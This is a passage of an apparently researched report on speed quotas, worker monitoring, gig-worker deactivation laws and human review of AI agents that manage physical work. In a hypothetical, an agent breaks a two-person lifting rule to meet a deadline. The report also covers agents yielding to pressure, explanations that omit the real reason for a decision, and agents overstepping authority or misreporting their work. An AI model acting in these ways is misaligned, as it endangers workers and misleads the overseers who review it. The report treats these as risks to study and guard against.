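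None of the commitments the department listed limits how fast people must work. Amazon emphasised that the agreement contained no claim of wrongdoing in the withdrawn citations and did not require it to adopt new safety controls. In the department's view, Amazon now has corporate-level duties that the department can enforce in court. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the agreement mainly regulates how Amazon looks for hazards and leaves most decisions about them to Amazon.

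Washington State challenged the pace of work at Amazon and lost. Its Department of Labor and Industries issued four citations between May 2021 and March 2022, covering warehouses in DuPont and Kent and a delivery station in Sumner, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. The Columbian reported that inspectors in Sumner said delivery drivers loading vans had too little time to lift properly or accept the help Amazon offered, and that the pace made the company's own safety training "impractical" to follow.

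After months of testimony, Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four citations in July 2024. He found that Amazon had a robust safety program and that the state had not persuasively linked high injury rates to specific jobs. The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the state's appeals board refused to review the decision that October, and that the department planned to appeal to superior court. The ruling does not prove that the pace was harmless, but it shows how hard it is to use a company's injury statistics to support a legal finding about a particular job.

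France used data protection law instead. In January 2024 its regulator, the CNIL, announced a €32 million fine against Amazon's French logistics company for what it called "excessively intrusive" monitoring (Insurance Journal, 2024). The CNIL objected to three measures based on the scanners. One recorded periods of more than ten minutes without a scan, another recorded inactivity just before and after breaks, and the third flagged items that a worker had scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data for 31 days.

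Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the court found all three measures lawful but held that Amazon had not justified keeping so much data for so long. The court did not see the measure of very fast scans as pressure to speed up, because it existed to catch handling errors. It is a rare example of software that flags people for working too fast.

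The French ruling therefore leaves employers fairly free to measure idle time, as long as they ignore short pauses and delete the records sooner. Privacy law governs what an employer collects and keeps, so it is an indirect way to address a target that is too high.

### Quota laws

Several American states have regulated the targets themselves. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse distribution centre or 1,000 across the state. Under the law, a quota is a speed or amount of work that workers must reach in a set time or risk punishment. Employers must describe each quota to workers in writing. They may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law, or punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota. Workers who think a quota broke these rules can ask for 90 days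 of their own speed data.

AB 701 also counts the time workers spend complying with safety law as productive time. This corrects one of the mistakes in the worked example, because software can no longer count the time a worker spends fetching a lifting aid as idle. The rule does not account for the physical strain of the work itself, so a rate of 400 items an hour could leave time for the toilet and the ladder and still wear out people's backs.

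The law also tells the state's labor commissioner to consider investigating any site or employer whose injury rate is at least 1.5 times the warehouse average. Amazon's national rate in 2023 was about a third above average, so it would not have triggered this provision. But ten of its warehouses recorded more than 17 injuries per 100 workers, which would have been high enough to trigger it.

A similar law took effect in New York in June 2023, and since June 2025 the state has also required large warehouse employers to run programs to prevent strain injuries. Minnesota and Washington have quota laws too. Washington's requires quotas to allow time for breaks, using the toilet and fetching safety equipment, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*.

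Enforcement has mostly concerned paperwork. In June 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon nearly $6 million for not giving workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, arguing that it has no fixed quotas and only compares workers with their colleagues. If a target that moves with colleagues' performance did not count as a quota, a company could use such targets to avoid the law altogether.

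In April 2025, Washington issued its first citations for warehouse quota violations, fining Safeway a total of more than $26,000 over a distribution centre in Auburn that often tracked breaks and movements to the minute to enforce strict, frequently changing quotas (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center*, 2025). A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a large company. Disclosure may matter more in the long run, because a worker with a written quota and 90 days of data can show a court what the software required.

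### Delivery times that kept getting shorter

Warehouse targets mostly cause back and wrist strain, but delivery targets can lead to fatal crashes. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of the country's two big food delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. It reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who missed the limit lost money and standing, so they rode against traffic and ran red lights to arrive on time.

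Suppose a delivery app allows 45 minutes for a trip, and riders finish in 38 by breaking traffic rules. Software that learns from completed trips, with no record of traffic violations, then shortens the limit. Careful riders are now late, so they either start taking the same risks or earn less and leave. Either way, the next batch of data comes from faster riders. This can happen even if the people who set up the system don't intend it.

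It is harder to measure how many crashes the time limits caused. *Renwu* cited police figures from Shanghai showing that in the first half of 2017 a delivery rider was killed or injured there every two and a half days on average. But the number of riders was growing quickly, so the casualty count does not show whether each trip had become more dangerous. In Britain, Christie and Ward (2019) surveyed about 200 people who drove or rode for gig platforms. About 42 percent said a collision had damaged their vehicle while they were working, and one in ten said someone had been hurt. Also in 2019, Zheng and colleagues linked time pressure and tiredness to risky riding and crashes among Chinese riders. Both studies relied on people's own accounts, collected at one time, and riders who have crashed may remember more pressure. Still, it is much easier to see how a tight deadline leads a rider to run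 a red light than how a picking rate leads to a bad back.

Within days of the article, Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait a few minutes longer, and Meituan said it would give riders eight minutes of flexibility. Many readers objected that Ele.me had passed the problem on to its customers. In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies told platforms to base time limits and on-time rates on a moderate standard rather than use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. The authorities addressed the subject again in a campaign against harmful algorithms in late 2024, and Meituan said it would phase out fines for late orders by the end of 2025. The effect on riders depends on whether lateness still affects the orders they get.

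India had a similar argument over ten-minute deliveries. After strikes by delivery workers, its labour minister pressed the platforms in January 2026 to drop the promise, and Blinkit, one of the largest, removed it from its advertising. Companies that make this promise say they keep it by putting small warehouses close to customers, which is also how Amazon explains its faster deliveries. A shorter distance makes a short delivery time safer, but a rider who leaves the warehouse four minutes late is under the same pressure as before.

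### What carries over to AI agents

Older management software cannot apply a safety rule unless a programmer has turned it into a number. A scanner cannot tell whether a worker is resting a sore wrist or chatting. An AI agent can read the rule that two people must move a heavy pallet, understand why it exists and notice that only one person is free. If a worker writes that her back hurts, the agent can give the job to somebody else. A careful deployer could therefore use an agent to correct some faults in the rate systems.

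The agent still has to give the rule enough weight. Masters and colleagues' manager agent treats some rules as absolute and others as penalties to weigh against the goal. Suppose Ana's agent loses 15 points for a missed deadline and 10 for breaking the two-person rule. It will break the rule whenever that is the only way to meet the deadline. A penalty of 20 would protect Ana tonight, but not on an evening when three late shipments would lose the agent 45 points. Only an absolute rule would protect her every time, and only if the agent recognises that the pallet counts as heavy and still has the rule in its working context. Luna, for example, had its staff handbook in storage for months but acted as if the handbook did not exist.

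An agent can also repeat the delivery platforms' mistake of learning from risks that happened to turn out well. If lifting a heavy pallet alone injures someone once in 500 attempts, an agent that has recorded 100 such lifts has about an 82 percent chance of having seen no injury. It could conclude from its notes that one person is enough and that working alone saves ten minutes. Unless someone has told the agent to treat a broken safety rule as a failure even when nobody gets hurt, it will learn to break the rule again.

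AI agents do not always push workers too hard. Luna was told to make a profit but still gave people days off that closed the shop. Petersson has said that developers are training models to follow goals more ruthlessly, so this leniency may not last, and deployers should not rely on it as a safety measure.

Quota laws fit agents badly in one respect. AB 701 is written for employers that can list their quotas in advance, but an agent may set a new deadline for one worker at four in the afternoon. If Ana works at a California warehouse large enough to be covered, and she could lose shifts for missing the deadline, an instruction to finish "this pallet by six" looks like a quota. The firm could not punish her for missing it without having disclosed it. The firm would have to tell its agent never to penalise a worker for missing a target that isn't on a published list, which is probably a good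 policy even where the law doesn't require it.

### Foreseeability

A deployer facing a negligence claim will want to argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent wrote, and California's AB 316 leaves that argument open. The history of speed targets makes it much weaker, because Ana and Ben need to show only that this type of harm was foreseeable, and people have long been getting hurt while hurrying to meet deadlines.

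American juries accepted this before algorithms were involved. Domino's used to guarantee delivery within 30 minutes. In 1993 a St. Louis jury awarded about $79 million, nearly all of it punitive, to a woman injured when a Domino's driver ran a red light. The parties later settled for much less, and Domino's dropped the guarantee that year. Domino's had never told its drivers to run red lights, just as the storage firm never told its agent to break the lifting rule.

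A firm that puts an agent in charge of physical work in 2026 can read the Senate report, the Chinese investigation and the quota laws, which legislatures passed because of injuries linked to work speed. The firm can answer that Amazon's critics failed to prove their case in Washington and that much of this evidence is correlational. That is a fair point about how many injuries speed causes, but a harm can be foreseeable before anyone has measured it precisely. Even without a controlled trial, a careful employer would worry about one person moving a heavy pallet against the clock.

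The Washington ruling matters more for causation. A picker with a damaged back has to show that the rate caused it, even though age, earlier jobs and thousands of movements may have contributed. Ana and Ben were hurt at a known moment by a pallet that one person was moving in response to one message. They don't need injury statistics to link the order to the harm, but they do have to show that the firm should have foreseen such an order.

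A company's research on its own system can hurt it in court, and a jury is likely to react strongly to a document that weighs injuries against productivity. This gives companies a reason not to do such research, but ignorance will protect them less as the published evidence grows. A deployer that tests its agent with a tight deadline and too few people, finds that it drops the lifting rule, and fixes the problem will be in a far better position than one that never looked. A deployer that sees the same result and keeps the six o'clock target unchanged will be in the worst position.

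## Can workers challenge an automated order, penalty or dismissal?

Instead of moving the pallet, Ana could have answered that the job needed two people and asked why the agent had assigned it to her alone. If the firm then stopped giving her shifts, she could have asked someone there to reverse that decision. Different rules govern each of these steps, and a worker who succeeds at one may fail at the others. Gig workers, who find jobs through apps, have been trying all three against software for years, mostly in disputes over deactivation, when a platform closes a worker's account.

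### Refusing an order

Platforms usually let workers turn down a job, but doing so often puts them at a disadvantage. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report on seven US platforms, describes a DoorDash pilot that offered the best-paid deliveries first to couriers who met several targets, including accepting 70 percent of the jobs they were offered. Couriers who decline too many badly paid or dangerous trips therefore get worse offers later, without any formal penalty.

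Customer complaints can put a driver's account at risk. NBC Chicago's *‘Heartbreaking’: Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* reports that JC Muhammad, a part-time Chicago driver, said he lost his account in 2021 after a complaint from a passenger who had asked him to break several traffic laws. This is his version of events, but it matches what drivers told University of Washington researchers in Seattle. The researchers concluded that fear of deactivation leads drivers to under-report unsafe conditions, according to Yoon-Hendricks (2023), *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*.

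A US regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects an employee who refuses a task because she reasonably believes it carries a real danger of death or serious injury. She must have no reasonable alternative and no time to call an inspector, and where possible she must first have asked the employer to remove the danger. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), where two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire mesh above a factory floor twelve days after a colleague fell through it to his death. Employers may not punish such a refusal, but the rule does not require them to pay for the work left undone. A worker who is punished has only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor and cannot sue under the Act herself.

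California's rule is stronger. An employer there may not dismiss an employee for refusing work that would break a safety law and create a real and apparent hazard, and an employee dismissed for such a refusal can claim lost wages. The National Labor Relations Act also protects employees who refuse together. In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. The Act usually does not protect employees who object only on their own behalf, or independent contractors.

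English law protects employees who refuse to work because of a danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent and could not reasonably be expected to avert. They need no minimum length of service. Since May 2021, workers who are not employees have also been protected from ill-treatment for such a refusal, after a gig workers' union won a case against the government.

Ana could probably rely on the English rule, since a tipping pallet can crush someone. In either country, the firm's best reply would be that she could have averted the danger by splitting the load. That argument is weak if the agent had told her there was no time to split it.

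### Getting an explanation

Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap*. It did not choose them at random, so the results describe only that group. Forty had lost access to an account at least once. A third of those got no explanation, most found the explanation unclear or not very clear, and over a third could not work out how to appeal. One Shipt worker was told that more than a tenth of her deliveries were late, although screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60. She took the online course Shipt required because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then closed her account for not taking the course, and reopened it only after she took it twice more.

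In New York, the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed nearly 350 surveys that a drivers' union had collected from deactivated drivers. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports that 70 percent of surveyed drivers removed by Uber and 76 percent of those removed by Lyft had received no prior notice. Drivers with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, so the true shares may be lower.

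### Data protection law and the Amsterdam rulings

European workers have tried to get explanations through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but it must then let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. Article 15 lets anyone ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. If the company makes Article 22 decisions, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved."

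Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can argue that it does not apply if a human took part. Uber made this argument when drivers it had accused of fraud sued in Amsterdam, saying that two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account for fraud. The district court accepted this in March 2021. On the same day, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain a fully automated decision, an order that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as a first for a Dutch court.

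A separate judgment, reported in April 2021, went further and ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court treated the dismissals as solely automated. Uber did not defend the case, so the judgment is weak evidence of whether a contested claim would succeed.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers in three linked cases. According to a note by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the court found that Uber's human reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records that the court also rejected trade secrecy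 as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Besides dismissals, the rulings covered Ola drivers' requests for information about its "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how it allocated trips, and Uber drivers' requests about matching, pricing and ratings.

The drivers had won the right to an explanation but had not got their jobs back. Uber then failed to explain fully, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) lists only two affected drivers.

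The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened both articles. In *SCHUFA* (2023) it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation to dismiss someone might fall under Article 22 even if a manager signs the letter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in terms the person can understand, and that a formula alone is not enough. The UK has instead loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies make most solely automated decisions as long as people can learn of them, comment, contest them and reach a human.

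### Deliveroo and Foodinho in Italy

Italian courts and regulators have dealt with the content of automated decisions as well as their secrecy. Deliveroo's Italian riders used to book shifts in an order set by a ranking, and a rider who missed a booked session without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead moved down the list. In December 2020, in a case brought by three unions, a Bologna court held that the ranking discriminated indirectly because it treated a rider who was ill or on strike the same as one who simply failed to turn up. The court noted that Deliveroo excused some absences, such as those caused by a fault in its own system, so it could take reasons into account when it wanted to. Deliveroo had already stopped using the ranking but still had to pay €50,000.

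In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery app Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. It faulted Foodinho partly because riders had no proper way to reach a human or contest a decision, including one that shut them out of work. The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024, following an inquiry that began after a 26-year-old rider died in a crash during a delivery in Florence. After his death, his account received an automatic message saying Glovo had deactivated him for breaking its terms.

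The Bologna ruling is probably more useful to workers under an AI agent, because the unions did not have to prove that anyone at Deliveroo meant to punish strikers. An agent that records who turned down work, but not why, could produce the same kind of ranking by accident.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, which also contains the presumption of employment, goes beyond the GDPR in several ways. Its rules on automated decisions, most of which also protect the self-employed, apply in stages:

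- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what kinds of decisions these are, and which factors count most.
- A human being has to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- The worker must get written reasons for such a decision no later than the day it takes effect. For other significant decisions she can ask for an explanation, and the platform must name a contact person with the authority to discuss it.
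- If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give her a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is no longer possible, compensate her.

Requiring a human to decide avoids the argument Uber had in Amsterdam over whether its decisions were "solely" automated, but it does not settle how well that person reviews what the software proposes.

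The rights are easier to use against an abrupt decision than a gradual one. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who stay on marketplaces for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. A worker who loses her account gets a letter, but one who drops from the first page of search results to the fifth may never learn that there is anything to contest.

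Most EU countries have not yet put these rules into national law. Like the presumption, the rules bind only digital labour platforms, so if the storage firm's own agent took Ana off the rota, she would have to rely on the GDPR.

### How often platforms reverse a deactivation

Published reinstatement rates seem to contradict each other. In Chicago, Uber and Lyft removed 20,659 drivers between 2019 and 2024, and city records obtained by DePaul University's journalism centre show that only 3.7 percent got their ride-hailing licence back. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) gives a newer total of more than 30,000, with fewer than 4 percent reinstated. In Seattle, University of Washington researchers found that about 80 percent of drivers who appealed with help from a union-run centre got their accounts back, based on 1,420 cases the centre had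 handled.

Much of this difference could come from whom each count includes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 drivers and 50 of them appeal with a union's help. If 40 of the 50 win, the union can truthfully report an 80 percent success rate, while the city's records show that 4 percent of removed drivers came back. The Chicago figure includes people who never appealed, some of whom had surely done what the passenger said, while the Seattle figure excludes drivers who did not qualify for help or never asked for it.

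New York has the same problem within a single city. In the union's survey, 95 percent of the 154 Uber drivers who appealed were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which is partly funded by Uber and helps drivers through Uber's own appeal panel, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in one year, or 90 percent of the cases it opened. In Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, Uber said it could not confirm that number.

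In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, nearly half of the 40 deactivated workers said the platform had eventually cleared them. That figure does not show what share of all deactivations are wrong. To estimate that share, an independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of deactivations, including those that nobody appealed.

The delay harms drivers even when they win. In Seattle, the median reinstated driver had been locked out for 111 days. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the city's compensation formula, which uses a driver's average daily earnings over the twelve weeks before deactivation. A driver who made $8,400 in those 84 days earned $100 a day, so 111 days would be worth $11,100 before interest. Few drivers seem to have recovered that much. The union counts over 1,400 reactivated drivers and about $3.5 million in payments, an average of about $2,500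 each. Most cases settle before arbitration.

### The platforms' case

Platforms say they have to act fast because some of the people they remove are dangerous. Verdicts such as the one in Jaylynn Dean's case give a company good reason to remove a driver after one complaint. Stricter liability to passengers may therefore make drivers' jobs less secure. Uber also says that permanent deactivation is rare, affecting fewer than 2 percent of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, and that most cases involve fraud or safety.

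Lyft and Uber both offer appeals. Lyft says that a second member of its safety team reviews the evidence and that needless deactivations hurt its own business. Uber says humans control its process. It also argues that showing drivers the complaints against them could expose passengers and help fraudsters avoid detection, according to Quartz (2026). The privacy concern is serious when a passenger has reported an assault and the driver knows where she lives.

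Safety is a much less convincing reason to withhold an explanation when the issue is ordinary paperwork. Over half of the cases in the Seattle study concerned minor matters, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy sent instead of an original. About 44 percent concerned passenger or vehicle safety. A driver interviewed by Walk-Morris says that Uber closed his account two weeks after he bought a new phone, because the company had flagged the login from another device. A platform could explain such decisions without endangering anyone.

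### Deactivation laws in the United States

Seattle passed the first American law on the subject in 2020, for ride-hailing drivers. A statewide law replaced it from 2023, with support from Uber, Lyft and the union. A driver in Washington State can appeal if she loses access for three days or more. The union-run resource centre asks the company for its reasons and tries to settle the case. If that fails, the company has to show just cause to a panel with a neutral member, and the panel can order reinstatement and back pay. Drivers accused of sexual or physical assault cannot use Uber's agreed process.

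Seattle then extended protection to other app workers, including couriers, from January 2025. Companies must publish a deactivation policy that is reasonably related to safe and efficient operation, give notice in most cases, hand over the records behind the decision and let workers challenge it. However, the city can enforce only certain procedural requirements until 31 May 2027, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. In March 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit rejected Uber and Instacart's argument that the law violated their freedom of speech. The companies have asked the court to reconsider.

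New York City's Local Law 52 goes further. It would require ride-hailing companies to prove just cause for removing a driver and to give 14 days' notice except in cases of egregious misconduct, and it could force them to take back some drivers removed since 2019. On 21 July 2026, a week before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it while the companies' lawsuits continue. Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law*, reports the judge's view that the law severely impaired the companies' contracts for the sake of a narrow class of drivers. Unions have asked the Second Circuit to lift the block. The New York and Seattle rulings do not directly conflict because they rest on different parts of the Constitution. Still, a city drafting such a law now would be wise to leave out the retroactive part.

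Illinois passed a law in August 2026 that makes an appeals process possible. Colorado requires companies to disclose their deactivation policies and, since August, to report deactivations to the state twice a year, according to Colorado Capitol Watch. Those reports could eventually provide better figures than surveys do.

These laws all protect app workers, but California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that could also cover warehouse workers. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions such as dismissing people or allocating their work must give notice, explain the decision on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

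### Log-offs, gaming and data requests

Workers were resisting in their own ways long before these laws. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research on how employers use software to direct, evaluate and discipline people, and called this resistance "algoactivism." Workers resist individually, for example by ignoring a recommendation or working out what a rating system rewards, and collectively, for example through online forums, unions and lawsuits.

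The best-known tactic is the mass log-off. Möhlmann and Zalmanson described in 2017 how Uber drivers agreed on forums to go offline together, so that the software would detect a shortage and raise fares. In 2019 a Washington television station filmed drivers at Reagan National Airport switching off their apps shortly before planes landed, which raised fares by over $10. DoorDash couriers later organised a campaign to refuse every order that paid less than $7, to teach the software that couriers would not take low-paying orders.

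These tactics can raise a day's pay, but the gains rarely last because the company can change the formula and some drivers always stay online to collect the higher fare. The tactics are also risky, since a platform may treat coordinated behaviour as manipulation. They work best when workers can see what the software responds to. Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on a marketplace that kept its scoring secret. Some experimented to find out what moved their scores, while others did less through the site to protect their scores.

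Requests for data have achieved more lasting results, though more slowly. The Amsterdam cases began with drivers' requests for their own records, backed by a union and a campaign group. FareShare, a tool that Rao and colleagues built with the union in Washington State, imports a driver's trip history and calculates lost wages in about two minutes, a task that had taken staff two to three hours. It also helps drivers who have lost their accounts, since they often cannot open their own earnings statements.

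An AI agent would change workers' tactics. It may have no fixed formula for them to discover, and it can offer each worker a different price, which makes it harder for them to hold out together. They may instead learn which wording gets a request for a day off approved.

### When the boss can answer back

Unlike a ride-hailing app, an AI agent can take in Ana's objection and withdraw the order, if its deployer has given it that power. If it lacks that power, talking to it may be worse than filling in a form, because the conversation takes up the worker's time and looks like a hearing. *Driven Out By AI*, a survey of 727 deactivated drivers by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, describes a broken appeals process that leaves Uber drivers stuck with chatbots.

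An agent may withdraw an order because a worker objected, without weighing the worker's reason. Luna and Claudius, for example, often gave in simply because someone asked. A deployer can test for this by sending its agent 100 equally forceful objections, half about loads that really need two people and half about light boxes. An agent that withdraws 48 of the dangerous orders and 4 of the harmless ones is responding to the facts, while one that withdraws 45 of each is responding to pressure.

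The agent's explanations also need caution because they may omit the real reason for a decision. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its reasoning models acknowledged a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one. Newer models may do better, but if Ana asks why she lost her Friday shift, a fluent reply doesn't prove the cause. The agent's instructions, notes and messages are better evidence, and they are closer to what the EU court requires in an explanation.

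Whether telling the agent counts as telling the employer could decide her case. The American refusal rule expects an employee to ask her employer to fix the danger before refusing the work. English law separately protects some employees who raise a hazard with the employer by reasonable means. Notice to a human foreman with authority to receive it is notice to the company. No court seems to have ruled on whether the same is true of an AI agent, but the firm's position looks poor. It told staff to take their orders from the agent and gave them no other contact that evening, so it can't reasonably complain that no person read the message. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats a message as received once it reaches a system the recipient uses for that purpose, even if no individual is aware of it. The Act covers transactions, not safety complaints, so it helps only by analogy.

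Proving punishment is harder. Suppose Ana refuses and the agent records that she "declined an urgent task." Over the next month it gives her fewer shifts because it ranks her as less reliable in its notes. The firm will say that no person knew about her refusal, so nobody could have retaliated. A court could answer that the notes belong to the firm and record the reason. But American retaliation law depends on motive, and a judge might not find one in a ranking. The Bologna court's approach would suit her better, since that court considered how the system affected people with a good reason to refuse.

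A careful deployer can avoid the problem by making any safety objection suspend the order until a person replies, and by keeping such refusals out of the records the agent uses to assign work. Ana's best protection is to name the danger in writing, ask for a human, and keep a copy on her own phone in case the firm closes her account.

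## Do the humans who supervise such systems catch their errors?

Companies and lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising human review. The EU's platform rules require a human to decide on account closures, and people at Andon Labs approved Luna's recommendation before acting on it. Human review protects a worker only if the reviewer would notice a bad decision and could stop it.

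### What a reviewer needs

European data protection authorities say that human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR must be more than a "token gesture". They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer also needs enough time and some protection against punishment for overruling the system.

Suppose the storage firm had required a shift supervisor to approve each of its agent's orders. He would probably have stopped the message to Ana only if he had all of the following:

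- **Information.** His screen shows that the pallet is heavy and that Ana is alone, not just "pallet 14, bay door, 5:50."
- **Time.** He can look at the order before the next ten arrive.
- **Competence.** He knows the two-person rule and understands how a load tips.
- **Authority.** If he refuses, the order does not go out.
- **No penalty.** He does not lose a bonus or his manager's goodwill when the truck leaves late.

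Supervisors may lack the authority to correct a system even when everybody agrees that it is wrong. Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in California, lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract in a new computer system, and other automated systems then shut him out. His managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it, according to The Conversation. The software was ordinary and badly designed, so the problem does not depend on AI.

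The time a supervisor can spend on each order depends mostly on how many he reviews. If the agent sends 300 orders a shift, spending one minute on each would take him five hours. If he sees only the 12 orders that involve heavy loads or someone working alone, he can spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour. Tomašev and colleagues treat the number of agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors as an open question.

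Supervisors are usually more likely to be penalised for blocking an order than for approving one. Blocking an order causes a delay that everyone can see that evening, but a supervisor who approves a dangerous order, such as one to lift a load alone, usually faces no penalty because most such lifts end without an injury.

### What managers report

The best figures on how managers see such software come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States during 2024, and weighted their answers to represent firms of different sizes and sectors.

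According to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI, 90 percent of the American firms used algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. TUAC (2025), the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, notes that 55 percent of the American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6 percent in Europe.

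About 60 percent of the managers said the software improved their decisions, but 64 percent had at least one concern about whether it was trustworthy. About 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable, 27 percent could not easily follow the software's logic, and 27 percent thought it did not protect workers' health well enough. Managers who can't follow the logic lack information, and those who don't know who is accountable may not know whether they are allowed to refuse.

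These are opinions, and a manager who never questions the software may have no concerns to report. The survey also predates most workplace use of AI agents, and its definition includes fairly simple programs. It shows that many managers already supervise people through software, but it doesn't show how many of the software's errors they catch.

In a mid-2025 survey by the careers site Resume Builder, about two thirds of American managers who used AI to manage people had no formal training in it. An adviser quoted in Gilman (2025) warned that employers who offer neither training nor clear guidelines risk unfair decisions.

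### Experiments on catching errors

In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job applicants with or without simulated AI recommendations. They chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased system, but when the system strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might do better. But people who choose fairly on their own are a poor safeguard if a biased recommendation changes their choices.

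Reviewers seem to add most when they are better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. As agents improve, reviewers will therefore find it harder to know when to overrule them, though the remaining errors can still hurt someone.

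*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well people review an AI agent's work. The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote each program, and the participant could read it, test it, question the agent and change the code before handing it over. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

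Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have revealed little. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

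Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. A shift supervisor who knows how to lift is therefore probably a better reviewer than a frequent AI user who does not.

A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Right after a task with a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden errors. If one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants also improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

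A supervisor might judge a lifting order more easily than a programmer judges an unusual billing case. But two thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained an error, and a working reviewer may see hundreds of good orders for each bad one. In the researchers' interviews before the experiment, several regular AI users said they checked less once a system had done well. If a supervisor caught 39 percent of dangerous orders, about six in ten would still reach a worker.

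In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of agent failures, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. Participants expected the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice. People who had already experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who had not. These are ratings, not measurements of how often people catch failures, but they suggest a precaution. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to keep screeners alert, and a deployer could similarly show supervisors dangerous test orders that are never sent to workers.

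### Calling the agent an employee

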